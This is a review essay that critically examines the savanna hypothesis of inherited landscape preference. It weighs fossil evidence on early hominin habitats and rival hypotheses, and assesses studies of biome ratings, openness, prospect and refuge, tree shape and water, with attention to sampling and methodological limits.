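In 1925, Raymond Dart described the first known *Australopithecus africanus*, a small-brained species that walked upright, and argued that open savanna with patches of woodland could have favoured humanlike traits. According to CARTA, for the next 50 years other researchers treated it as fact that early hominins (the human line after its split from chimpanzees) lived on open savanna.

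Domínguez-Rodrigo (2014), in *Is the "Savanna Hypothesis" a Dead Concept*, describes a growing consensus that savannas played no significant part in the beginnings of human evolution, because researchers have linked early hominins to dense woodland and sometimes to forest. Domínguez-Rodrigo disagrees, arguing that a savanna is a mosaic of habitats rather than a treeless plain, so trees near a fossil do not show that the animal lived outside a savanna.

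The anthropologist Tim White, in a comment published with Domínguez-Rodrigo's review, dismisses the argument as "word games". White's main evidence comes from Aramis in Ethiopia, where *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early hominin, lived 4.4 million years ago. The snails, birds and small mammals found with it suggest woodland, and the most habitat-sensitive species suggest fairly closed woodland. White adds that landscapes with some open grassland existed before humans and chimpanzees split, so the appearance of grassland cannot by itself explain why hominins arose.

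Ancient soil chemistry gives less clear evidence. One team used it to estimate that trees and shrubs covered only 5% to 25% of Aramis. White objects that the team calibrated its method partly with forests outside Africa. When calibrated with East African sites alone, the method gives a range of 9% to 78%, from nearly open grassland to dense woodland. White relies on the animal fossils to narrow that range.

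Lorenzo Rook, another commentator, describes a similar problem with the Pikermian fauna, a much older group of fossils. Most of the species ate a mixture of foods and relatively few were grazers, which suggests that they lived in evergreen woodland rather than the African-like savanna researchers had usually assumed. Rook would keep the savanna hypothesis but wants palaeontologists to agree on what "savanna" means.

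The case for savanna is stronger for a later period. A third commentator distinguishes a second phase, between about 3 and 2.5 million years ago, when African savannas continued to expand and plausible ancestors of our genus, *Homo*, appeared. Timmermann, Raia and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Past climate change effects on human evolution* that *Homo* emerged in dry grassland and shrubland. Chemical evidence and pollen suggest that its early members favoured open, grassy places. If a taste for savanna evolved then, it makes little difference that *Ardipithecus* had lived among trees more than a million years earlier.

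Fossils and tools are better evidence of where hominins lived than of where they would have done best. Timmermann and colleagues distinguish the conditions a species could tolerate from the subset it occupies. Rivals or barriers may keep it out of habitat that would suit it. The record is also patchy, and much of it comes from a few unusually rich sites.

### Moving with the climate or adapting to it

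The habitats kept changing. Slow variations in the Earth's orbit and tilt shifted the tropical rain belts, so parts of Africa alternated between wet and dry. Between about 1 million and 800,000 years ago, the main ice-age cycle lengthened from 20,000–40,000 years to 80,000–120,000 years. In later cold periods, average global temperatures fell by as much as 5 °C.

A population whose surroundings dry out can follow its old habitat or stay and adapt. Timmermann and colleagues describe a standard model in which the edge of a growing population advances at a minimum speed of v = 2√(ακ), where α is its growth rate and κ measures how readily people spread out. If, for illustration, the population grows 2% a year and κ is 12.5 square kilometres a year, the edge advances one kilometre a year. The population could then keep up with grassland that moved no faster than that.

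The savanna hypothesis depends heavily on whether people kept up with their habitat as the climate changed. If they did, the old cues would have stayed reliable and selection would have kept the old taste. If they fell behind, selection would have favoured people who liked the features that indicated food and water in their new surroundings, or who could learn which features did. Repeated climate swings are also a reason to expect broad tastes. A liking for fresh water would have helped people almost anywhere, but a fixed liking for dry grassland would have misled them whenever the best food was in the woods.

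Clothing and fire helped later human species spread into colder places, and such inventions may have mattered more than any change in taste. According to Škorić and Kišjuhas, Jared Diamond objected in 1993 that human ancestors began settling outside savannas millions of years ago, so they had plenty of time to evolve a taste for other landscapes. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the hypothesis, but less so for the weak form, because time alone does not change an inherited preference. If water and long views were also useful in the new places, selection would not have worked against a liking for them.

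Joye complains that researchers on landscape preferences pay almost no attention to the debates about where early hominids lived, and often assume it was the savanna. Joye cites a 1998 review by Potts, which found that early hominids had lived in forests, savannas and open woodland.

### Rival ancestral habitats

Other hypotheses also propose an inherited taste, but for a different place or cue. According to the forest hypothesis, humans evolved mainly in closed forest. This fits White's account of *Ardipithecus* but not the evidence on early *Homo*. The grassland–woodland hypothesis proposes a mixture of the two habitats. It is hard to distinguish from a savanna hypothesis in which savanna already means a mosaic.

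According to the Pleistocene hypothesis, a second period of selection in ice-age Europe "refreshed" a taste formed in Africa. Rathmann and colleagues argue that in warm periods, elephants, rhinos and giant deer grazed heavily enough to keep the forests open. In cold periods, mammoths and woolly rhinos roamed steppe and tundra, and patches of trees grew in the milder intervals. As the ice retreated, birch woods returned about 14,500 years ago, and open woods of pine and birch lasted until about 10,300 years ago. By the time farmers reached southern Central Europe, around 5500 BC, dense forest had grown there. The farmers cleared small parts of it, creating open land like the steppe they had come from.

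The history shows that open country was available to many Europeans for a long time, but not that a liking for it helped them survive. Farmers had a good reason to cut down trees whether or not they liked open views, because crops need light. The hypothesis also applies only to people with ancestors in ice-age Europe. It would gain support if these people liked parkland more than other people do, after accounting for upbringing. Rathmann and colleagues offer the hypothesis as a heuristic tool and call for studies that consider genes, environment and development together.

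Fukano and Soga (2024) propose in *Greenery hypothesis* that humans adapted to repeated cycles of severe drought and returning rain. In their view, people came to respond negatively to a lack of greenery and positively to its presence, and used these responses to adjust how active they were. In a drought, for example, a lethargic person might have saved energy that a cheerful one would have wasted looking for food. Greenery is therefore a cue about timing as well as place, because the same valley could be brown one year and green the next. This would explain why a few potted plants might lift someone's mood in an office, even though the office does not resemble good habitat.

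The hypothesis is attractive because it needs only one cue and does not depend on exactly where our ancestors lived, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Alongside a dataset posted in 2022, Fukano and Soga reported that a survey of about 7,000 people in several countries gave some support to their predictions, but the abstract of the 2024 paper does not mention the survey. Even a clear preference for green would not show that drought produced it, since green plants also provided food and shade in years of good rain.

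### Choosing the ancestral habitat after the results

With so many candidate habitats, someone who thinks landscape preferences are inherited can explain almost any survey result. A preference for open grassland could come from early *Homo*, which lived there, and a preference for forest from *Ardipithecus*, which lived among trees. A preference for cold steppe could come from ice-age Europe, and a preference for the local scenery could mean that learning has masked an older taste. Each explanation is plausible, but a researcher who chooses one only after seeing the results has not tested whether the preference is inherited.

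The word "savanna" can be defined loosely in the same way. A liking for woods counts against the hypothesis if savannas were open grassland, but may not if they were mosaics of grassland and woodland. Joye quotes Peter Kahn's suggestion that the savanna hypothesis should be replaced by "a broader account of genetic predispositions to inhabited landscapes". That account probably fits the fossil evidence better, but humans and their ancestors have inhabited so many landscapes that it rules out very little.

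Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing a period and a set of cues before they ask anyone what they like. Someone who picks early *Homo* is committed to dry, open country and would have to count a general preference for rainforest as a failure. It would also help to compare scenes in which the proposed cues conflict. A savanna in the dry season has scattered trees and a long view but yellow grass, while dense rainforest is green and has almost no view. The strong savanna hypothesis predicts that people will prefer the savanna, and a simple version of the greenery hypothesis predicts the forest.

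## Ratings of whole biomes

Researchers have used photographs to test the strong form of the savanna hypothesis since the early 1980s. Savanna has ranked first in some samples, third in others and next to last in one.

The best-known of these tests is by Balling and Falk (1982), in *Development of Visual Preference for Natural Environments*. They took the savannas of East Africa as the single ancestral habitat and expected an inherited preference for savanna to show most clearly in children, before experience could mask it.

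### Savanna and age in the United States

Balling and Falk used 20 slides, four each of savanna, desert, tropical rainforest, coniferous forest and deciduous forest. Their 548 subjects included third, sixth and ninth graders, college students, adults, senior citizens and professional foresters. Subjects rated each slide twice on a six-point scale, once for how much they would like to live in such a place and once for how much they would like to visit it.

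The elementary-school children liked savanna significantly more than any other biome. From mid-adolescence on, people liked the more familiar landscapes just as much as savanna. According to Synek and Grammer, every age group liked desert least, and none of the subjects had ever been in a tropical savanna. Balling and Falk concluded that their results gave "limited support" to an innate preference.

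If Americans learned to like savanna, the preference should be weakest in the children, who have had the least time to learn it. But an eight-year-old in the eastern United States has already spent years on lawns and playgrounds, which look much more like savanna than like rainforest. The children and the pensioners also grew up decades apart, so some of the difference between them could be generational.

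Synek and Grammer found a similar shift in Vienna using computer-generated landscapes that varied in tree cover and hill height. They asked 104 children (average age 10.8) and 84 adolescents (average age 15.2) whether they would like to live or spend a holiday there. The children preferred few trees and low hills, while the adolescents preferred wooded mountains. However, open, low country was one of the two landscapes the children knew from around Vienna. The open scenes were also visually simpler, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for savanna from a preference for simple images. Synek and Grammer concede that children may come to like more complex images around puberty.

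Two other American studies, both described in Han's *Responses to Six Major Terrestrial Biomes* (2007), found less evidence of a preference for savanna. Woodcock showed 200 college students 24 slides each of savanna, hardwood forest and rainforest. They liked hardwood forest best and rated the other two about equally. Lyons showed most of Balling and Falk's slides to 281 people, who preferred all three kinds of forest to desert but did not prefer savanna to the other biomes.

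Lyons left out one of the four savanna slides because it was too different from the rest. It was relatively green, and Balling and Falk's subjects had rated it above the others. With only four slides, one that scores two points higher than the other three raises the average for the whole biome by half a point.

### The Nigerian result

Falk and Balling (2010), in *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference*, showed photographs of the same five biomes to people living in Nigeria's rainforest belt. The participants overwhelmingly chose savanna scenes as the most desirable place to live.

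This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis. In most studies, people may like parkland simply because they grew up with it, but these people grew up near rainforest, so familiarity should have led them to prefer rainforest over savanna.

The Nigerian participants who preferred savanna could have learned about it without living there. The review *Evidence-based art in the hospital* mentions 80 African teenagers and adult students who preferred savanna while living in other landscapes, apparently the same sample. Students have textbooks, and most have seen photographs and films. Northern Nigeria is largely savanna, so people in the south could easily have heard about it from relatives or traders. They might also associate open land with farms, roads and towns.

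People's answers could come from ordinary reasoning about where to live. Someone who lives near rainforest knows about the damp, the insects and the work of clearing land, but a photograph of savanna shows none of the drawbacks of living there. Researchers could check this by asking people who live in savanna the same question. If they chose rainforest, both groups might simply prefer the place whose problems they don't know.

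### Texas and Brazil

Han tested 274 students at Texas A&M University. On nine-point scales, 92 of them rated the beauty of each of 48 slides and how much they liked it. The other 182 rated how well each place would help them recover from mental fatigue or stress. Han had started with 200 slides from around the world. Four professors judged how well each one represented its biome, and other judges scored its photographic quality, complexity, openness and water. Han then kept eight per biome.

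The students liked coniferous forest and tundra most, and grassland and desert least. When Han adjusted the scores for complexity, openness and water, tundra moved narrowly ahead of coniferous forest, by 6.35 to 6.21, and the bottom two did not change. In the adjusted scores for liking, tundra was significantly ahead of both grassland and desert, but coniferous forest was significantly ahead of desert only.

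Tundra's high rating is odd, since nobody thinks that humans evolved there. Han attributes it to the choice of slides, most of which showed high mountains, with only a few showing the flat, featureless Arctic kind of tundra. The grassland slides had a similar problem, since only two of the eight showed fairly smooth ground with scattered trees, the landscape that the savanna hypothesis is about.

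Moura and colleagues tried to remove some of the distractions in earlier studies. They used pictures without water or animals and edited the skies so that their blues differed less. Their 321 adults came from three places in north-eastern Brazil:

- The 189 city dwellers were students at a university in Recife.
- Another 50 people lived in a national park in the Caatinga, a dry region of scrub and low forest that looks much like savanna near their homes.
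- The remaining 82 lived in Limeirinha, a farming village beside a patch of Atlantic forest that loses some of its leaves each year.

Everyone rated two pictures of each of six biomes, and two of cities, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores alongside Han's unadjusted scores. Han's scale ended at 9, so the order within each column is more informative than differences across a row.

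| | Texas students | Recife students | Caatinga residents | Limeirinha residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 5.87 | 8.94 | 9.37 | 8.85 |
| Coniferous forest | 6.34 | 8.16 | 8.82 | 8.44 |
| Savanna (grassland in Texas) | 4.92 | 7.41 | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| Deciduous forest | 5.41 | 7.01 | 7.26 | 6.95 |
| Tundra | 6.25 | 7.29 | 6.43 | 6.29 |
| Desert | 4.37 | 6.91 | 6.54 | 5.94 |
| City | – | 6.65 | 7.44 | 7.32 |

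Savanna ranked third in all three Brazilian groups, 1.4 to 1.8 points behind rainforest. These scores count against the strong form of the savanna hypothesis, and equally against the idea that people like whatever they know. The Caatinga residents preferred rainforest to savanna, which resembles their own surroundings. The villagers rated deciduous forest, the closest match to their local woods, below savanna. The Recife students rated cities lowest.

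Moura and colleagues suggest that media coverage of the Amazon may have taught Brazilians to admire rainforest. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why coniferous forest came second in all three groups and first in Texas. Few of the Brazilians can have known coniferous forest well, and it did not flourish in tropical Africa, so neither familiarity nor a preference for humans' ancestral habitat explains its high ratings.

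Moura and colleagues also asked each person to look at one picture and rate six feelings, including pleasure and safety. Rainforest got the highest safety ratings, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people feel safest where they can see a long way. But the 50 Caatinga residents were spread over 14 pictures, so only three or four of them rated each one, and their ratings showed no significant differences between biomes.

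The paper's claim that the findings "conclusively show" there is no evolved preference for savanna is too strong, because the subjects were all adults from one part of one country. The findings do count against a universal adult preference for savanna, if the pictures were a fair sample.

### What a few photographs can establish

That proviso is important because photographs of the same biome can differ enormously. In Han's study, the lowest-rated of the 48 slides showed coniferous forest, even though coniferous forest had the highest average liking rating before adjustment. The highest-rated slide showed tropical forest.

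We can use Han's figures to estimate how much the choice of pictures might have affected the Brazilian result. If the ratings of different pictures of a biome have a standard deviation of s, the average of n pictures has a standard error of s/√n. Among Han's slides, s was 1.23 for tropical forest and 0.48 for grassland. Suppose that the Brazilian pictures varied as much. With two pictures of each biome, the standard error of the difference between them is:

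√(1.23²/2 + 0.48²/2) ≈ 0.93

The gap Moura and colleagues found was therefore only about 1.5 to 2 times the error expected from the chance selection of pictures. It is suggestive, but much weaker than their significance tests imply, because those tests compare people's ratings and ignore that other pictures might have scored differently. Recruiting 3,000 more Brazilians would only measure more precisely how much people like the same few photographs. Using eight pictures per biome would halve the error. Han's analysis handled variation between pictures more carefully, because it counted each slide as a single data point.

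The Brazilian pictures were also not a random sample. They came from Pixabay, a free stock photo website, and the search links in the paper sort the results by popularity. Popular pictures may flatter rainforest more than they flatter savanna.

Another problem is that biome ratings may partly reflect how green the landscapes looked when they were photographed. Synek and Grammer report that Balling and Falk's subjects rated two dry-season savanna slides lower than the greener ones. Deciduous forest did well in the studies by Balling and Falk, by Lyons, and by Woodcock, which all used slides from spring and summer. It came only fourth in Han's study, where two of the eight slides showed sparse leaves and a third showed leaves turning orange-brown.

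Research on advertising suggests the same thing. Moura and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people in Spain responded best to advertisements showing lush green forest, which is typical of that country. They may simply have preferred familiar scenery. *Desert or rain* (2013), by the same researchers, Hartmann and Apaolaza-Ibáñez, then compared two groups from places with contrasting climates. The researchers made advertisements for one product, each showing a city or a different kind of natural scenery, and measured people's attitudes and emotional responses to each.

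Both groups preferred landscapes with plenty of green vegetation and clear water. Neither favoured savanna or the habitat it had grown up in. Hartmann and Apaolaza-Ibáñez think this is consistent with an evolved taste, and it would also fit Fukano and Soga's drought-based greenery hypothesis. But when a scene has both greenery and water, it is impossible to tell which one people were responding to. A person can also like an advertisement without caring much about the place in it.

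Biome may be the wrong unit of analysis. Han found that biome labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in the students' overall reactions to the slides, while complexity, openness and water accounted for about 45%. Together they accounted for about 70%, so the labels captured something that the three features missed, perhaps partly greenness. Photographs of whole biomes vary all these features at once, but controlled images can vary them separately.

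### Liking a picture and wanting to live there

The savanna hypothesis is about where people settle, so asking people where they would like to live tests it more directly than asking which picture they like. Falk and Balling asked the Nigerians about living in the landscapes shown. Han asked for personal liking, for whatever reason, and Moura and colleagues asked how much people liked each landscape. A student in Texas could love a photograph of an alpine meadow without wanting to spend a winter there, so the Nigerian and Texan results need not conflict.

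The wording of the question may matter little. In Han's study, the average scores that slides received for beauty, liking and the two measures of recovery had correlations above 0.95 with one another. Different groups of students gave these ratings, and some of the questions were about wanting to stay longer or feeling that one belonged there. Students seem to form one general impression of a slide and report it whatever the question is. But none of them had to imagine moving to the place shown. People who do imagine it may think of jobs and heating bills, which would make their ratings weak evidence of any inherited taste.

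Researchers can avoid relying on a question's wording by measuring reactions that people don't state. In *Explicit Not Implicit Preferences Predict Conservation Intentions for Endangered Species and Biomes*, Echeverri, Callahan and colleagues (2017) did this with 57 Canadian university students. In a sorting task, the students pressed one key for pleasant words and one biome, and another key for unpleasant words and a different biome. If people are faster when forest shares a key with the pleasant words, that suggests a quick positive association with forest.

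By this measure, the students preferred forest and ocean to grassland and tundra. They gave the same order when asked directly, as did 463 people in an online survey. Grassland's poor result on a test of fast reactions is some evidence against the view that the inherited taste is a fast, automatic reaction. But the test is imperfect, because "grassland" may not bring scattered trees to mind, and people can also learn quick associations. The students' individual scores on the sorting task also did not match their stated preferences.

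People in both samples liked a biome more if they were more familiar with it. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.68 for the students and around 0.5 for the online sample. This disagrees with the Brazilian results and with a survey that Rathmann and colleagues describe, in which students rated beaches and lakes highest and marshes and swamps lowest, regardless of familiarity. Parks, which represented savanna in that survey, ranked in between. Echeverri and colleagues measured familiarity by asking people directly, while Moura and colleagues inferred it from where people lived. People may seek out and read about biomes they already like, so liking could produce familiarity as well as the reverse.

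### An inborn taste that experience changes

Falk and Balling interpret the American and Nigerian results together as evidence of an innate preference for savanna-like settings that experience and culture later modify. On this reading, American children show the preference fairly plainly, and American adults have also come to like the woods they grew up near. The adults liked savanna and familiar landscapes equally, so the inherited preference would have survived alongside the learned ones.

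It is unclear how experience is supposed to affect preferences. In the United States, it apparently made people fonder of their local woods. If it had done the same in Nigeria, people there should have liked rainforest about as much as savanna, but they overwhelmingly chose savanna. A defender can reply that living near a rainforest puts people off it. This may well be true, but experience would then have had the opposite effect in Nigeria to the one it had in the United States.

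The Caatinga residents' ratings are harder to explain. They live in country that looks like savanna, so if familiarity makes people fonder of a landscape, they had both an inherited and a learned reason to put savanna first. Instead, they preferred rainforest by 1.8 points, the widest gap of the three Brazilian groups. Years of drought may have made them like dry country less, or beautiful pictures of the Amazon may have made rainforest more appealing. But if experience can make people like their surroundings either more or less, the theory predicts nothing about adults until someone specifies in advance which experiences have which effect.

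The savanna hypothesis makes a much firmer prediction about children. Young children in a rainforest village, a dry region and a large city should all prefer savanna, and their tastes should diverge as they grow up. A fair test would use many pictures of each biome, match them for greenness and water, and ask the children where they would like to live. If the youngest children in all three places preferred forest, or if each group already preferred its own surroundings, there would be little evidence of an inborn preference for savanna that experience later modifies. Following the same children for several years would also show whether their tastes change with age.

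The children would have to be younger than Balling and Falk's third graders. UChicago News reported that in a 2019 study by Meidenbauer and colleagues, the older the children were, the more their preferences resembled their parents'. An eight-year-old who likes savanna may therefore have picked up some of that taste at home.

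## Tests of openness, shelter, trees and water

The weak form of the savanna hypothesis predicts that people will like open ground, shelter with a view, spreading trees and water wherever these occur. Researchers have tested these preferences one at a time.

### Open ground

Most participants in North American, European and East Asian studies have preferred moderately to highly open landscapes. But most of the participants in these studies lived in cities, and a large share were university students. Hägerhäll and colleagues tested whether people with very different lives shared this preference.

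Researchers built a landscape on a computer and made nine versions of it, combining three levels of hilliness with three densities of vegetation. They kept the viewpoint, plant species, weather, lighting and ground texture the same so that differences in these could not explain people's choices. Each of 140 people looked at all 36 possible pairs of pictures and chose the place in each pair where they would rather live.

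Two of the seven groups were Swedish students. One group studied landscape architecture, and the other studied mostly linguistics and speech therapy. The other five groups were indigenous communities in South America and South-East Asia. Linguists who had worked in these communities for years adapted the question to each language, because the English word "live" can mean either being alive or having a home. They asked the Makasae of East Timor which land they wanted to build a house on. The Jahai of Malaysia traditionally move camp every few months, so the linguists asked them about the best place to dwell and didn't mention permanent houses.

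Most people's choices were not fully consistent. Someone might choose picture A over B and B over C, but then C over A. The researchers therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each picture a positive score and treats choices as partly random. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose a densely wooded picture scores 6, a half-open one 3 and an open one 1. People should choose the wooded picture over the half-open one with probability 6/9, or about 13 people in a group of 20. They should choose the wooded picture over the open one with probability 6/7, or about 17 in 20, and the half-open picture over the open one with probability 3/4, or 15 in 20. Only the ratios between the scores matter, so scores of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions.

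The model can also be used to test whether people judge terrain and vegetation separately. The two features act independently if hills halve a picture's score at every density of vegetation, and they interact if people like dense vegetation on flat ground but dislike it on hills. Hägerhäll and colleagues found significant interactions in both Swedish groups and none in the other five groups.

All five indigenous groups preferred the densest vegetation, and they generally preferred flatter ground. Both Swedish groups rated the picture with medium hills and medium vegetation highest, but the preference for half-open land was statistically clear only among the landscape architecture students.

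Each person also picked the picture that looked most like the landscape where they grew up. The last column shows how many people had liked that same picture best.

| Group | People | Surroundings | Liked their childhood landscape best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokono, Suriname | 25 | Villages between savanna and rainforest | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Makasae, East Timor | 15 | A town on a cliff and a dry plateau | 8 of 15 (53%) |
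| Jahai, Malaysia | 17 | Mountain rainforest | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Makalero, East Timor | 19 | Forested mountains with small farms | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Wayuu, Colombia | 20 | Semi-desert with sparse vegetation | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Landscape architecture students, Sweden | 21 | Mostly farmland and forest | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| Other students, Sweden | 23 | Mostly farmland and forest | 2 of 22 (9%) |

If people had picked both pictures at random, about 11% would have matched, so the Swedes showed no attachment to their childhood landscapes. Attachment seems to have been strong among the Lokono. Fourteen of them said one picture looked most like home, and eight of the fourteen liked it best. Another eight chose a different picture as home, and six of them liked that one best.

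But familiarity doesn't explain the whole result, because the Wayuu also preferred dense vegetation, and they herd goats in dry country with hardly any permanent water. They may have been thinking of shade and grazing. The Jahai say they chose forest because it is "cool" and therefore "healthy" compared with cleared land. All five indigenous groups live in the tropics, where shade is more valuable than in Sweden.

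The Jahai, the only foragers in the sample, chose dense vegetation, which is a serious problem for openness as a universal preference. Townsend and Barton (2018), in *The impact of ancient tree form on modern landscape preferences*, suggest that present-day foragers may show ancient adaptations more clearly than city dwellers do. A defender could reply that people who have lived in rainforest for so long may have adapted to it, but then foragers' preferences don't show what people evolved to prefer on the savanna.

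The Swedish result also supports an inherited preference less strongly than it appears to. The landscape architecture students were in their fourth or fifth year and had studied theories of environmental psychology, several of which predict a preference for half-open land. Hägerhäll and colleagues suggest that students who are used to surveys may work out what varies between the pictures and choose the most balanced one. They also cite a Norwegian study of farmland in which openness predicted the preferences of students in landscape professions but not those of the general public.

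The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, and they differed in more than culture. The Lokono participants were 67 on average, while the Swedish students were in their mid-twenties. Most of the Swedes were women, whereas 15 of the 17 Jahai were men. The difference in sex probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have had the opposite effect. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *The effects of landscape on visual preference and fatigue recovery* that women tend to favour sheltered landscapes and men open ones. Age and schooling are harder to rule out as explanations.

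The 36 choices each person made are also not independent of one another. The model has no term for individual taste, so a few people who always chose the densest picture could make their group's preference look more certain than it was. Because the participants were volunteers, larger groups might not have represented their communities better. The five communities are not independent either, because the Makasae and Makalero are neighbours with closely related languages, and the Lokono and Wayuu languages are also related.

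Hägerhäll and colleagues describe an older study by Sonnenfeld that also found disagreement about vegetation. It compared Inuit students and teachers in three Alaskan villages with outsiders who worked in the Arctic and with students in Delaware. The outsiders liked rugged land and vegetation more than the Inuit did, and the Delaware students liked vegetation even more. Among the Inuit, inland caribou hunters preferred more vegetation and more hills than people from the two coastal villages. These differences fairly closely match people's surroundings and how they made a living.

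Openness may also matter only when a place is attractive. Franěk (2023), in *Landscape Preference*, compared open and closed scenes that were either attractive or unattractive. Among attractive scenes, the open ones averaged 4.44 and the closed ones 3.85. Among unattractive scenes, the open ones averaged slightly lower, at 3.12 against 3.35. If people simply liked long views, the open scenes should have scored higher in the unattractive group too.

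"Density of vegetation" may also combine two things that people feel differently about, trees and undergrowth. Townsend and Barton describe an experiment in which 60 people from Melbourne and the countryside rated photographs of possible parks. Both groups favoured wooded scenes with little undergrowth. People can walk and see quite far under tall trees if the ground is clear, so those who like many trees don't necessarily like being hemmed in. An experiment that varied trees and undergrowth separately might help reconcile the Swedish and indigenous results.

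### Prospect and refuge

A flat, densely vegetated place offers plenty of refuge but little prospect, so the indigenous groups' choices fit only half of Appleton's idea that people like to see without being seen. Other researchers have tested both halves directly, mostly on Western students.

Dosen and Ostwald (2016), in *Evidence for prospect-refuge theory*, collected 34 quantitative studies of prospect, refuge and two of the Kaplans' qualities, mystery and complexity. They classified each finding as supportive, neutral or contrary and counted the results. They call their review a meta-analysis, though that term usually means combining effect sizes from many studies. The count is a useful overview of the research, but it gives an experiment on 15 people as much weight as one on 300.

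| | Supportive | Neutral | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect in landscapes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Refuge in landscapes | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mystery in landscapes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prospect in interiors | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Refuge in interiors | 2 | 12 | 3 |

All six supportive landscape studies count in favour of prospect, but in three of them people liked the scenes dominated by prospect least. They preferred a balance of prospect and refuge, or the edge of a wood with cover close by. These results support Appleton's combination of prospect and refuge, but they are evidence against a simple liking for wide views. Three of the six studies were experiments from a single unpublished master's thesis.

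In another of the supportive studies, people judged an open view safer than a closed one, as Appleton would expect. But they did not like the open view more, and the men preferred the setting with less refuge. If selection had favoured a preference for safe places, judgements of safety and liking should be more closely related than this.

The contrary landscape results all come from several controlled experiments by Stamps. In one, increasing the depth of the view did not make people more comfortable. In another, which tested only men, more refuge did make a scene more comfortable, but a tree line 60 metres away was more comfortable than one 80 metres away. When Stamps repeated that test with both men and women, participants found a wide-open view more comforting than a view over a fence. Across this work, Stamps concluded that prospect and refuge had effects very near zero. Only the venue,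 meaning the kind of place in the picture, clearly mattered.

Dosen and Ostwald are also concerned about sample sizes. Of the 29 studies with participants, 16 had 20 people or fewer, and the larger studies tended to give more neutral results. We would expect this pattern if small studies were published mainly when they happened to find an effect, though the larger studies may also have asked different questions.

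The interior results are a poor test of an inherited preference. Five of the studies analysed the geometry of houses by Frank Lloyd Wright, an architect famous for combining snug corners with long views, but did not measure anyone's preferences. The other studies suggest that people like spacious rooms. This could be an inherited preference for open views carrying over to a setting our ancestors never saw, but large rooms are also easier to move around in, and people may associate them with wealth.

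The evidence for prospect and refuge is inconsistent, and the more consistent part favours a mixture of the two. None of it is specific to savannas, since a wood's edge, a rocky hillside or a lake shore with bushes can provide the same mixture.

### The shape of trees

Tree shape offers a more specific test, because the typical trees of the East African savanna look distinctive. The umbrella thorn, *Acacia tortilis*, has a short trunk and a wide, layered crown, so a person could climb it quickly and rest in its shade. If human ancestors relied on such trees, people might still find the shape attractive.

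Orians and Heerwagen tested this in 1993 with black-and-white photographs of trees. According to Townsend and Barton, the study's 102 participants found trees more attractive if they had low trunks, layered crowns, and crowns that were wide for the tree's height. Sommer and Summit (1995), in *An exploratory study of preferred tree form*, used simple computer drawings so they could vary the crown and trunk separately. Seven classes of students preferred large crowns with short, thin trunks. A short trunk would make a tree easier to climb, but it is less clear why a thin one would.

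The best evidence that the preference is widespread comes from Sommer and Summit's *Cross-National Rankings of Tree Shape* (1996). College students in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Australia, Israel and Japan judged the attractiveness of trees of various shapes. In all six countries they preferred spreading and rounded trees to conical and columnar ones. Sommer added in the Los Angeles Times' *Our love of trees has primeval roots* that tall pines were the least liked even in Scandinavia, where triangular trees are very common. That counts against the idea that people prefer the trees they grew up with.

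Lohr and Pearson-Mims (2006) reasoned that if the savanna hypothesis is correct, spreading trees should produce strong emotions as well as look attractive. For *Responses to Scenes with Spreading, Rounded, and Conical Tree Forms*, they showed 206 people at Washington State University urban scenes containing spreading, rounded or conical trees, or inanimate objects. According to Townsend and Barton, the participants liked the spreading trees best and felt happier looking at them. The scenes showed ordinary city streets, so the preference did not depend on a savanna-like background.

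Other results fit a preference for the umbrella thorn less well. *Exploring resident preferences for street trees in Melbourne, Australia* reports a survey in which 192 residents rated photographs of 36 trees. They preferred medium-sized trees with rounded or oval crowns and fairly broad or coarse leaves, whereas the umbrella thorn has a flat top and tiny leaflets. Residents choosing a street tree may be thinking about pavements and parked cars, but people now live with trees under these conditions.

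Richard Coss and Michael Moore showed preschoolers in Israel, Japan and the United States four kinds of tree, including an umbrella thorn that animals had not browsed. They asked which tree the children would climb to hide, which they would sleep in and where they would feel safe from a lion. On these questions, 60% chose the umbrella thorn, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But when asked which tree was prettiest, the children chose an Austrian pine most often, followed by the umbrella thorn.

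The preschoolers could have chosen the refuge tree without inherited knowledge, even though few would have had any experience of escaping from a lion. A child who has climbed playground equipment can see that a tree with low, wide branches is easier to climb than a pine. The preschoolers' answer about beauty is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Selection is supposed to have made useful trees look good, but the children recognized the useful tree and thought the pine was prettier. The pine's resemblance to a Christmas tree may have made it more appealing, at least to the Americans.

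Adults fairly consistently prefer broad crowns to narrow ones, although much of the evidence comes from students. This preference may not come from the savanna, since oaks also have spreading crowns and many trees grow broader in the open than in a crowded forest. Rounded trees also did well in Sommer and Summit's comparison, so the results show a preference for broad trees over narrow ones more clearly than a preference for savanna trees over other broad trees.

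Townsend and Barton's own explanation doesn't really depend on the savanna. They argue that climbable branches protected the earliest primates, about 65 million years ago, long before any hominin walked on grassland. On this account, people like broad trees because their ancestors were primates, and savanna trees happen to be climbable. Townsend and Barton also think research on single trees should be kept separate from research on woods and parkland. That seems right, since many people who dislike a lone conical tree may admire a coniferous forest, which both the Texan and the Brazilian participants ranked high.

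Climbability is also easy to offer as an explanation once the results are known. Townsend and Barton describe a comparison of 384 Australians and 250 American students in which both groups especially liked scenes with willows. They ask whether this was because willows are so climbable. The reason could be climbability, the water that willows often grow beside, or the unusual look of their drooping branches, so the result fits many theories of landscape preference.

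### Water and shiny surfaces

The case for an inherited preference is simpler for water, because nobody can live long without it. People also probably like water more consistently than the other three features. Dosen and Ostwald note that researchers often find a preference for water views, which people perceive as calming. In one of Stamps's experiments, people found a lake the most comfortable of the views and a glacier the least. Both are fresh water, but only the lake looks like a place where a person could drink and stay warm.

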